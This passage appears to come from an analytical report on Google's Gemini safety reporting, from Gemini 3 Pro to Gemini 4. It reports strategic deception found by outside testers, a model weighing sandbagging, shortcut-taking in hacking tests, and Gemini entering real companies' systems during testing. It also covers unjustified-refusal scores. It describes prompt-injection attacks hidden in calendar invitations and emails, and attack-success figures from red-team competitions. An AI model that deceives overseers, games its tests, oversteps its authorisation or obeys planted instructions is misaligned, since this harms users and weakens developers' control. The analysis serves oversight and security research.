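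Google reported the effects as odds ratios, the highest about 3.6. An odds ratio compares the odds of a change in one group with the odds in another, so its practical meaning depends on how many people the flashcards persuaded. An odds ratio of 3.6 means the chatbot persuaded about 16% of people if the flashcards persuaded 5%, or about 78% if the flashcards persuaded 50%. Google did not publish the underlying rate, and Zvi complained that the ratios could mean anything from almost no effect to near-universal success.

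Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when nobody had told it to persuade. Google did not say how often. Zvi concluded that the figures must be pretty bad. He may be right, but the omission is weak evidence either way, because Google also withheld figures that would probably have made it look good, such as the fall in jailbreak vulnerability.

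An outside group sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful answers. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports much less reassuring results from a later test, which asked recent models to argue for harmful positions. GPT and Claude models almost always refused on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without a jailbreak. The two tests do not strictly contradict each other, because they used different prompts and probably different definitions of harm. A model can also have a low average rate of harmful answers over 75,000 varied prompts and still have a high rate on the most serious requests.

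The weapons results depend partly on a change in the alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier reasoning mode, had reached the threshold for these weapons, and Google at first could not rule out that it had reached the CCL. Google revised its framework in September and considered the new threshold "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". There is a good case for this, because knowing the theory does not give a novice the laboratory skills to make a weapon. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new threshold, although it beat Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and showed no significant change on a test of virology troubleshooting. But Google published neither threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old one.

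Google did publish some unflattering material. Its staff read transcripts of the tests and found several in which the model identified its environment as artificial. A model that detects this could deliberately do badly to appear harmless, which researchers call sandbagging. Google found no examples of sandbagging, and published extracts from the model's reasoning, including one in which it considered sandbagging and rejected it.

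The card also reports ordinary content-safety scores, comparing Gemini 3 Pro with its direct predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is more useful than the comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google DeepMind made in the spring. Violations of Google's content rules fell by 10.4 percentage points for text, but rose by 0.2 points across languages and by 3.1 points for questions about images. Google labelled both increases "non-egregious". Unjustified refusals seem to have risen by 3.7 points, since that score has the same label. Google said the new model did better on safety and tone "while keeping unjustified refusals low". That is fair for text, which Zvi considers the most important of the three content tests, but the other two got worse.

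### Who tested the model, and when

Hassabis and colleagues wrote that Google had given early access to "bodies like the UK AISI" and obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others. Google had named the same four groups to TIME in August, after 157 days, but this time it named them on the day of release.

The model card does not name any of the four or describe any outside testing. In the FSF report, Google DeepMind gives the testers' findings but calls the testers only "third party evaluator(s)", so readers cannot match the findings to the names in the launch post. Given their specialities, it is a fair guess that Apollo did the tests for deception and Dreadnode some of the hacking tests. The report does name Panoplia Laboratories, but for a separate trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. That trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini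 3, and Google used its preliminary results without publishing them.

The names matter because one of the outside findings was unfavorable to Google. The testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", meaning that the model sometimes deceived users or developers about what it had done. Google's experts agreed that this could affect people who use the model as an agent, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was bad at avoiding detection. Google left the finding out of the card, where the row on misalignment gives only Google's own test results. The card also omits that the testers on radiological and nuclear risks rated the model's potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels.

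At least some of the outside testing came before release. Google wrote that the outside results informed its decisions about the CCLs, and that it judged the model acceptable to deploy based on internal and external tests. However, the outside testers had worked on an earlier version. Google relied on its own capability tests, which showed no material difference between that version and the final one, instead of asking the outsiders to test again. This is a sensible compromise if the versions were similar, because testing takes time and developers often change a model until shortly before launch.

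UK AISI's role is less clear. "Early access" on launch day implies that the institute received the model before the public, unlike with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google gave no dates and did not say whether the institute had finished any tests. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote on 11 December that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. They again named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers and called Gemini 3 "our most intelligent and secure model to date", but added no findings. The UK AI Security Institute says the test results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* are a selection of aggregated results meant to show general trends.

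Of the names and dates that the parliamentarians had asked for, Google supplied some names and no dates.

### What reviewers made of it

Zvi called the FSF report "highly frustrating to read" because Google kept withholding the figures a reader would need. He thought Google collected and presented its content-safety scores in ways that were importantly worse than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. He also noted the lack of third-party reports. But he did not think Gemini 3 posed a frontier safety problem or that Google had been wrong to release it, and he was considering using it as his main model.

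A reader in the comments could not understand why Google had not named its testers and wondered whether they included government institutes. The launch post answered part of that question. The reader also wanted known testers to confirm Google's basic account at release, even if their full reports took longer. That confirmation would have been more useful than names alone, and would not have required anyone to publish sensitive details. The reader did credit Google for publishing the card and safety results with the model, "rather than a month later".

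Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, reported that Gemini did worse than GPT, Claude and Grok on jailbreaks, help with biological weapons, overconfidence, deception and harm by agents. Zvi cited this as a "no, not really" to Google's claim of "most secure model yet". The results count against Gemini for anyone choosing between companies, but they don't show that Google's claim was false. That claim, like the one in May, compared the model only with Google's own earlier ones, and several of the items Hendrycks listed concern safety rather than security.

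### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro as a public preview on 19 February 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The index of model cards gives the same date for the model's card. Constellation Research's *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) quotes Google describing the model as "a step forward in core reasoning".

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is nine pages long and in ten places simply refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card, including for the model's training data, known limitations, safety policies and main risks. This is defensible where nothing has changed, since Google built the new model on the old one, but it works badly for the FSF tests. For more detail on these, Google links to the Gemini 3 Pro report, which can't contain the new model's results because it was published three months before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out.

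The details would have been worth having. Google concluded that the model was still below every CCL, but several results had moved closer.

- **Weapons.** Gemini 3 Pro's information had been accurate and "occasionally actionable". Google now called the information "highly accurate and actionable", though still not complete or novel enough at critical stages.
- **Cyberattacks.** The model was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro. Google did not say by how much.
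- **Machine learning research.** The average score on RE-Bench rose from 1.04 to 1.27, where 1 matches a human-written solution. On one task, the model cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, against 94 for the human solution.
- **Misalignment.** The model succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had consistently solved.

In November, Google had written that Gemini 3 Pro's aggregate score on RE-Bench was "substantially below" the alert threshold. It gave the average of 1.04 only in the February card, so until then readers could not see that the earlier model was already about level with the human solutions. Google had no obligation to set the threshold at human level, because these are short tasks and the CCLs concern the work of whole research teams, but "substantially below" gives a different impression without the score.

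Google described no outside testing in its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi called the card thin and the content-safety scores "a wash" compared with Gemini 3 Pro. Two of the three safety scores were slightly worse, and tone had improved by 0.02 points. Google nevertheless wrote that the new model outperformed the old one on safety and tone, repeating its earlier summary almost word for word.

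Google had also announced an upgraded Deep Think on 12 February (Willison, 2026, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*). The index lists no separate card for it, although Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had one. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card a week later, Google reported FSF tests that focused on Deep Think mode. If those results were for the upgraded version, the delay in publishing them was much shorter than in spring 2025 but longer than in November.

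### Gemini 3.5 Flash

Google launched the Gemini 3.5 family in May 2026 at I/O, its annual developer conference, starting with the smaller Flash model. In *Gemini 3.5*, Google wrote that it had built the family with "frontier safeguards" and strengthened its protections against cyberattacks and weapons. It said this made the model less likely to produce harmful content and less likely to refuse safe requests by mistake. Google did not describe the family there as its "most secure".

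Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) is the model's card, a web page equivalent to about three printed pages. The index dates it 19 May. The table compares its content-safety scores with those in the two earlier cards. Changes are in percentage points, and a minus sign means an improvement in every row except tone.

| Measure | Gemini 3 Pro against 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro against 3 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash against 3 Flash |
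|---|---|---|---|
| Text violations | −10.4 | +0.10 | −3.9 |
| Multilingual violations | +0.2 | +0.11 | −2.6 |
| Image-to-text violations | +3.1 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Tone of refusals | +7.9 | +0.02 | +8.9 |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7 | −0.08 | +0.8 |

The scores for harmful content support Google's launch claim, but the score for unjustified refusals does not, because it was slightly worse than Gemini 3 Flash's. Google may have meant only refusals on cyber and weapons topics, for which it published no figures.

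The card also leaves out the new safeguards. In the launch post, Google described safety training and interpretability tools that check the model's reasoning before it answers. For risks and mitigations, the Gemini 3.5 Flash card refers readers to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, which refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card. That card was written mostly in November 2025, before Google announced these safeguards.

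Google did not run the full FSF tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash. It reasoned that the model was unlikely to reach a CCL because Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable overall and had reached none. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* used the same reasoning, which was convincing there because Gemini 3 Flash was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro. The reasoning is weaker for Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google advertised in its launch post that the model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro at coding and at working as an agent, skills that matter for both cyberattacks and machine learning research. On one test of programming in a terminal, it scored 76.2% against 70.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google ran extra cyber tests and reported, without scores, that the model was below the CCL, but it reported no such tests for machine learning research.

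Google said in May that it expected to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, and a full set of tests might have come with that model. But The Decoder reported that Google had still not released Gemini 3.5 Pro when it shipped three more Flash models. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page listed only one safety report, for Gemini 3 Pro.

During the week of the conference, an interviewer asked Tulsee Doshi, by then a vice-president of product at Google DeepMind, about the "tension between safety and product quality". In Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind's Tulsee Doshi says AI's next phase depends on user trust* (2026), Doshi described a spectrum from not answering, through answering with nuance, to an answer that "maybe goes too far", and said Google was always looking for the right balance. Google had used the same trade-off to explain the Flash results in 2025. The interviewer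 did not ask how a fast release schedule affects testing or documentation, and Doshi did not discuss it. Doshi said that Google now evaluates its models for sycophancy and for safety when they act as agents, but the Gemini 3.5 Flash card contains no results for either.

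## Gemini 4 and its safety and security report

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, ten months after Gemini 3 Pro. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". This time Google first gave access only to a small group of cyber defenders. It released the model to everyone else on 13 October, when it also published a model card and the Safety & Security Report. Two weeks later Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and released it in the same two steps.

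| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| From 30 September | Argon | Selected cyber defenders |
| 13 October | Argon | Developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers |
| From the week of 28 October | Carbon | Selected cyber defenders |
| 10 November | Carbon | Developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers |

### Defenders first, without guardrails

The early users came through Google's Fairwind Program. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the program's members as a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. They use Gemini to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

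They also got a different version of Argon from the one the public later received. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reports that Google gave it to them without its cyber guardrails, which restrict what the model will do in hacking-related work. Defenders have a decent reason to want this, because showing that a flaw is real often means writing an attack that exploits it, and a model with guardrails may refuse.

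The head start also makes sense. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's claim that Argon found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. If a model can find flaws like that, hospitals should have a chance to patch them before anyone with a Gemini account can look for them. But the arrangement relies on Google's vetting and on members keeping their accounts safe, since a stolen Fairwind login would give an attacker the unrestricted model.

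### Did early access count as deployment?

The 60 parliamentarians asked Google in 2025 to define "deployment" because so much depended on when it happened. Argon's deployment date depends on which definition is used.

| Definition | Was Argon deployed before 13 October? | What was due by then |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentarians' letter: the public can use the model | No | Nothing yet |
| Google in April 2025: the production launch | No | Nothing yet |
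| Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), April 2026: "first external deployment", except low-risk cases such as a few trusted testers | Probably | Google's own assessment, but no publication |
| California's Senate Bill 53: available to a third party, unless mainly for development or evaluation | Probably | A public transparency report |

Google published on time by the standard its British critics proposed. Its record on Argon is much better than on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use for three weeks before its first model card appeared.

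California's definition is less favorable to Google. Fairwind members are third parties, and they had access in order to repair software, which is ordinary use of a product, not evaluation of the model. On that reading, Google owed the public a transparency report when the first defender got access, and the Safety & Security Report came up to 13 days late. Google could reply that such a limited release was partly a trial. It may also have had an earlier version of the model card, which can serve as the transparency report. Google DeepMind lists the card as "Updated 13 October 2026", but it puts "Updated" beside almost every card in its index, so the word is no real evidence of an earlier version.

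The FSF exception for trusted testers doesn't fit the Fairwind release very well either. The members may have been few and trusted, but a strong hacking model without guardrails is hard to describe as low-risk. Google should therefore have finished its assessment before 30 September, though the framework let it keep the results private.

Google opened the model to everyone at 16:00 UTC on 13 October with the post *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which describes the company's approach to safety and security, followed two hours later.

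### What Google claimed about security

Google no longer led with "most secure" in its four launch posts for Argon and Carbon. It used the headlines and summaries to describe what the models could do. It had not put the phrase in a headline in 2025 either, so this is only a slight sign of a change in approach.

The word "security" stayed prominent but took on a different meaning. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes the model as "our strongest model with state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". This refers to Carbon's skill at working on the security of other people's software, and a model can be excellent at that and still obey an instruction planted in an email.

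TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, an entry in a software directory, lists the figures behind the claim. Google tested Carbon with the guardrails off on three cybersecurity benchmarks, and it scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, 71.0% on CWE-bench and 54.8% on ExploitGym. These scores are relevant to Fairwind members. They also show how much the guardrails have to hold back to prevent misuse, because attackers also check whether flaws are exploitable.

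Google also said that Carbon's success rate at writing secure code was double Argon's in an internal test. It did not give the rates, so the increase could have been from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%.

Google did make one claim about hijacking. According to TrustList, it reported a 0.0% attack success rate for Carbon on an indirect prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Google ran the test itself, but this claim is still better than "our most secure model yet" because Google named a test that another organisation designed and gave a result that others can try to reproduce.

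In 2025 Google compared Gemini's security only with that of its own earlier models. When it launched Argon, it claimed to beat "other frontier models", but on general ability. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, found no rival's name in the text of the launch post or the model card. The names were in an image of a 19-row table comparing Argon with three models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Argon was ahead on 13 rows, tied on one and behind on five, and Google had produced Argon's score on ten of the rows. The audit found outside support for one headline result, on the Vals Index, where Argon was 1.9 points ahead of a model that Google had left out of its table.

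### What the report covers

The Argon report is more than three times as long as the one for Gemini 3 Pro, and the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card had about two pages on safety. Google named the Gemini 3 report after its own framework, but the Argon report's title, "Safety & Security Report", is close to "Safety and Security Model Report", the term in the EU's Code of Practice. Google may have written the report partly with the Code in mind.

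| Subject | Gemini 2.5 Pro card, April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro report, November 2025 | Argon report, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models | None | Included | Separate sections for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and AI research |
| Outside testing | Not mentioned | Findings from unnamed testers | An overview, plus a section for each of the three kinds of misuse |
| Strength of misuse safeguards | Not covered | Described, without refusal or jailbreak rates | An eight-page chapter of evaluations |
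| Loss of control and alignment | Not covered | Tests for misalignment | About 27 pages on loss of control, then a separate alignment assessment |

A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what route, and where an AI model would help them. Google had already used threat models for Gemini 3 Pro. For those on weapons, it drew on published literature, case studies, surveys of experts and its own staff's judgement, and warned that its estimates of harm were "highly uncertain". The threat models are new compared with the spring 2025 cards, but Google had started publishing them a year before Argon.

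Google DeepMind's Argon report improves on how Google had presented outside testing. The AI Agent Index, an online catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, notes that Google mentioned outside testers for the Gemini app without naming them. In the Argon report, the chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation each include a short section on independent testing, roughly a page long, so readers can at least see which risks outsiders examined.

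The assessments of loss of control against Google's capability levels have no separate section on outside testing. Loss of control is the risk that a model acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Outside testers' most awkward finding for Google in 2025, strategic deception in Gemini 3 Pro, concerned this risk. Google may have put outside work on the subject in the general overview, but a separate section would still have been worth having because a company is poorly placed to be the only judge of whether it can control its own model.

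The chapter on misuse safeguards fills what was probably the largest gap in the Gemini 3 documents. In November 2025 Google claimed better protection against misuse for cyberattacks but published only a measure of the model's hacking skill. For Argon, Google DeepMind evaluated the safeguards themselves. Coverage evaluations examine how much of the potential misuse the safeguards cover, both for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Robustness evaluations examine jailbreaks, and Google assesses how severe a jailbreak is as well as whether it works. Severity matters because a jailbreak that gets one vague answer is much less serious than one that reliably gets detailed help.

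### Biological and cyber risks

In the report, Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the company's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Eleven months earlier, Google had placed Gemini 3 Pro below every CCL, although it was above the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

"Could not rule out" is weaker than a finding that Argon had reached the levels. The CCLs concern real-world harm, such as whether a model would help someone with limited resources cause a disaster, which nobody can test directly. Google has to infer it from benchmarks, trials and expert opinion, which work well enough when a model is far below the level but badly when it is close. Google had the same doubt about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and weapons before it changed the alert threshold. The doubt returned with Argon under the revised framework, so it is harder to attribute to an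 oversensitive test.

Argon's safety therefore depends much more on its safeguards. A jailbreak does limited damage if a model clearly lacks a dangerous skill, but if the model may have that skill, the safeguards are most of what prevents a malicious user from getting help. Google DeepMind describes several layers of safeguards.

- Training shapes which requests the model will help with.
- Safeguards at the time of use can intervene while the model is handling a request.
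- After launch, Google monitors use and takes action against accounts.
- "AI control" covers monitoring and preventing harmful actions by the model itself, as opposed to its users.
- Trusted access, through Fairwind, keeps the least restricted version for vetted defenders.

The last of these explains how Google could release Argon without cyber guardrails and treat the release as part of its safety plan. Defenders get the full model, while the public gets the restricted one. The safeguards in the report include no equivalent programme for biology, which is reasonable, since far fewer people need a model's unrestricted help with dangerous pathogens than with software flaws.

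Google's CCL assessment for weapons takes about five pages and the one for cyberattacks about two. Harmful manipulation, which Google still treats as an exploratory area, gets about 11. Length is a crude measure, and a detailed account of what Argon can break into might help attackers. But outsiders most need to be able to follow the cyber assessment, because Google had already relied on a new and largely undescribed cyber test to place Gemini 3 Pro below the CCL.

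The weapons chapter also has a short section on whether the model detected that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. Such behaviour could make a reassuring result misleading, and Gemini 3 Pro had sometimes recognised that it was in a test. Google DeepMind also assessed Argon for weapons and loss-of-control risks against Tracked Capability Levels, the lower tier of risk it introduced in April 2026.

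### AI research and loss of control

The report's findings on AI research are more reassuring. Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and development, which is directly relevant to the CCL for accelerating AI research. It also found that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. The two findings are compatible because automating some steps speeds up the whole process only as far as the remaining human work allows.

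Google DeepMind supplements its individual test scores on loss of control with an overall assessment of about 11 pages. One section sets out the assumptions behind the assessment, so critics can dispute a particular assumption instead of the conclusion. A separate alignment assessment covers specification gaming, cheating and overreach. Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of a task while missing its purpose, as Gemini 3 Pro did when it found unintended shortcuts in two of Google's hacking tests. Overreach means doing more than the user authorised.

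In a recent incident, reported in September 2026, Gemini entered real companies' systems during Google's testing, which is very like overreach. No heading in the report's cybersecurity chapter or loss-of-control assessments refers to the incident. Any discussion of it would fit best under overreach or in the overall assessment of loss of control. It deserved its own heading, because a model breaking into a real company's systems during a test is more direct evidence about control than most of what a laboratory can deliberately measure.

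### Carbon and the smaller models

Carbon's documentation started worse than Argon's. Google DeepMind's model card index had no card for Carbon more than a week after the model was announced, though it already included another model's card from 5 November. Argon was the only Gemini 4 model listed, so no smaller version had a card either. That version of the index is too early to show whether Google had a card ready on 10 November, when *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model's public release. For the defenders who got Carbon first, the problem under California's law is the same as with Argon.

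Argon's report is a poor substitute for one on Carbon. Google called Carbon its strongest model and advertised its cybersecurity skills, so an assessment that left Argon's cyber level in doubt cannot show that Carbon is below that level. Google could reasonably apply the same safeguards to both models, but it would still need to retest them on Carbon, since a stronger model may be easier or harder to jailbreak and is more useful to an attacker once jailbroken.

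Some outsiders had access to Carbon before the public did. TrustList reports that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release. This is closer to what the parliamentarians wanted than the arrangement for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which UK AISI received only after the public did. But the directory entry doesn't include the agency, dates or results, which the parliamentarians had asked for. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, also scored Carbon independently while listing no public access for developers. Access of that kind, mainly for evaluation, would not count as deployment in California.

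The Fairwind Program also revives the worry Bankston raised in April 2025, that Google might stop publishing results for specialised models such as one adapted for cybersecurity. Fairwind opened with such a model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which Google called its most advanced cyber model. Google DeepMind lists a card for Gemini 3.8 Flash but no separate one for the Cyber version. Google may cover both in one card, as it does for Gemini 2.5 Flash and its image version, but the index entry for that card names both models.

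## How outsiders tested Gemini's resistance to prompt injection

Google itself measured the 0.0% attack success rate for Gemini 4 Carbon and produced the earlier published results for Gemini 2.5. But outsiders were attacking Gemini before Google first called it "most secure". Some attacked products such as the Gemini app, and others compared the underlying models with competitors' models.

### Attacks on Gemini products

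In early 2025, an attacker could hijack a Gemini assistant by sending its user a calendar invitation. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant, using instructions planted in invitations, emails and shared documents.

An attack began when the user asked Gemini about meetings, emails or documents. The researchers got the assistants to delete calendar events, leak emails, reveal the user's location, stream video of the user over Zoom, and open an apartment's windows. The researchers attacked only their own accounts.

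Nassi and colleagues wanted to disprove the belief that such attacks require expensive hardware, expert knowledge or inside access to the model. They scored each threat on its potential harm and practicality, and rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. This figure does not measure how often a given invitation would work.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes and met the researchers on 6 March. In a statement of 26 June, it said it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter link handling and classifiers that detect planted instructions, and that all users had these before the paper came out in August. Google described the techniques as "theoretical", although the researchers had carried out the attacks and recorded them on video. Otherwise it seems to have handled the report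 well. The researchers estimated that fixes could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

The assistants ran on models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro at the time, so the attacks are not evidence about Gemini 2.5. But Google had known about the attacks for 87 days when it called Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family in May, and it was still introducing some of the product defences in June. Anyone who took that claim to describe the Gemini app would have overestimated its security.

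In July, IT Brew (2025) reported a second demonstration, in which 0din, a group that studies AI security, used a hidden instruction in an email to plant a phishing message in Gemini's summary of it. A user who trusted the summary might then contact a fake support agent and hand over a password or money. Gemini only writes text in this attack and takes no risky action, so a confirmation step would not stop it. Google's own email test would not have caught it either.

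The security company Tenable found three more flaws, all since fixed. According to Tenable's *The Trifecta*, they affected personalised search, a cloud assistant that could pick up planted instructions from logs, and Gemini's browsing tool, which an attacker could use to extract a user's saved information and location.

### Which failures count against the model

An attacker can make an assistant leak an email only if the product passes the attacker's text to the model, the model follows the instructions in it, and the product carries out the resulting action. Only the second step is a failure of the model. Google's fixes for the invitation attacks were all changes to the product, and they could have worked without any change to the model.

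It is therefore fair to judge a claim to have the "most secure model" only by how often the model obeys planted instructions when no outside safeguards protect it. A flaw in a browsing tool doesn't refute the claim, and a list of product safeguards, like the one in the Gemini 3 Pro safety report, doesn't support it.

People who use Gemini in Gmail depend on the model and the product together, but Google has described its tests of the two combined without giving results.

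Anthropic did publish results of this kind in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. It used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, against versions of Claude that were operating a computer. With 200 attempts against Opus 4.5 in its standard mode, Shade succeeded in 28.6% of cases without additional safeguards and 14.3% with them. These percentages are consistent with only 14 scenarios, so the improvement may be a drop from four successes to two. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safeguards made no clear difference at 200 attempts. Still, readers could distinguish the model's own resistance from the effect of the safeguards.

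### Gemini 2.5 Pro in open competition

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. In one held with UK AISI in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, including unreleased ones from Google DeepMind and its rivals. Antares reports in *Actual Status of AI Agents' Safety* that attackers compromised nearly all the agents within 10 to 100 attempts. This result describes the industry as a whole and gives little indication of how Gemini compared with other models.

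A later competition, at the end of 2025, gives a clearer answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a web page. The attacker usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final answer to the user.

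Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result and Claude Opus 4.5 the best.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 19,600 | 12,000 |
| Attack success rate | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 37 of 37 | 13 of 37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the target of about a fifth of the successful attacks but only 7% of the attempts. It took the harmful action roughly 16% of the time, and in about half of those cases its answer gave the user no hint of what had happened.

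Gemini 2.5 Pro was weakest when operating a computer, where attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time, compared with 8.9% when using tools. Google's published tests had covered functions such as email and calendars, not computer use. Without the computer-use scenarios, the model would still have ranked last, but by a much smaller margin.

Google had said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse in the company's own tests partly because it was more capable. The competition gives this explanation little support. More capable models were, if anything, slightly harder to hijack, although the correlation was not statistically significant ($r = -0.31$, $p = 0.3$). Kimi K2, a Chinese model, scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on it succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues think that a developer's training methods matter more than capability.

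The organisers had some stake in the results. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but none from Google, and the OpenAI and Anthropic models did well. But the organisers hid the models' names from participants. Amazon also helped design the scenarios, yet one of its models was among the easiest to hijack when the researchers later reran successful attacks. Google DeepMind has since become a partner, according to the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which counts six rounds of the competition up to August 2026.

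The success rates don't measure the risk to an ordinary user, because attackers could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually have neither advantage. The comparison between models is sounder, since most faced a similar number of people, between 130 and 160.

The competition included no older Gemini model, so it couldn't test Google's claim that Gemini 2.5 was its "most secure". That claim could be true even though Gemini 2.5 was the least secure of the 13 models in the competition, which came from about nine developers.

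### Gemini 3 Pro against old attacks

Google said that Gemini 3 was more resistant to prompt injection but gave no figure. Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the competition, adding Gemini 3 Pro to the models under test. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro because some of the attacks were chosen because they had already worked against it. The researchers took at most nine attacks per model from each of the 41 scenarios, so no more than 369 can have come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If all 369 worked again, leaving them out lowers its attack success rate to about 36%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate on the remaining attacks would be at most about 19%, so attacks would still succeed roughly half as often against the newer model.

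A more serious problem is that nobody had built any of these attacks against Gemini 3 Pro. Google's researchers had the same problem in 2025, when old attacks made Gemini 2.5 look much more secure than new ones did. Most of the attacks in the collection also came from models that were easier to attack, and attacks that beat a weak model tend to fail against a strong one. The result is therefore good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro improved on its predecessor, but not a reliable measure of how well it would resist an attacker who studied it.

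### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker can usually try more than once. Suppose, as an invented example, that one attempt succeeds 5% of the time. If attempts are independent, all ten fail with probability $0.95^{10}$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

If a model stops 95% of attacks, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 attempts, the chance is above 99%.

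Real attempts aren't independent. Suppose instead that nine in ten scenarios are completely safe and that attacks on the tenth work half the time. One attempt still succeeds 5% of the time on average, but ten attempts succeed only about 10% of the time, because repeated attacks always fail in the safe scenarios.

Gray Swan measured this effect for the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, using attacks from its first competition that had worked on several models. The figures below compare the measured rates, taken from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, with the rates expected if each attempt were independent.

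| Attempts | Measured for Claude Opus 4.5 | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The Decoder reports rates of up to 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 but doesn't say which model reached that figure. Claude does lead at 100 attempts, but its lead is much less impressive than a 4.7% attack success rate alone suggests.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this comparison, which it published to launch a competing product. Gray Swan ran the test, which makes the result more credible, but Anthropic decided to include it in the card. Anthropic also warned that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security, and it used the adaptive Shade attacker only on its own models. The card therefore shows that Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Claude against known attacks, but not how the two would compare against an attacker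 that adapted to each. Anthropic said that Claude was not immune to prompt injection either.

An attack's measured success rate can depend as much on how the test counts attempts as on the model. Google measured a 63.8% success rate for the best attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 8.5% for the same model in the competition. Google used many queries to refine a trigger and counted only the finished version's results, while Gray Swan counted every attempt, including the failed drafts. The scenarios also differed, so the lower figure does not mean that outsiders found the model safer than Google did.

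### From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4

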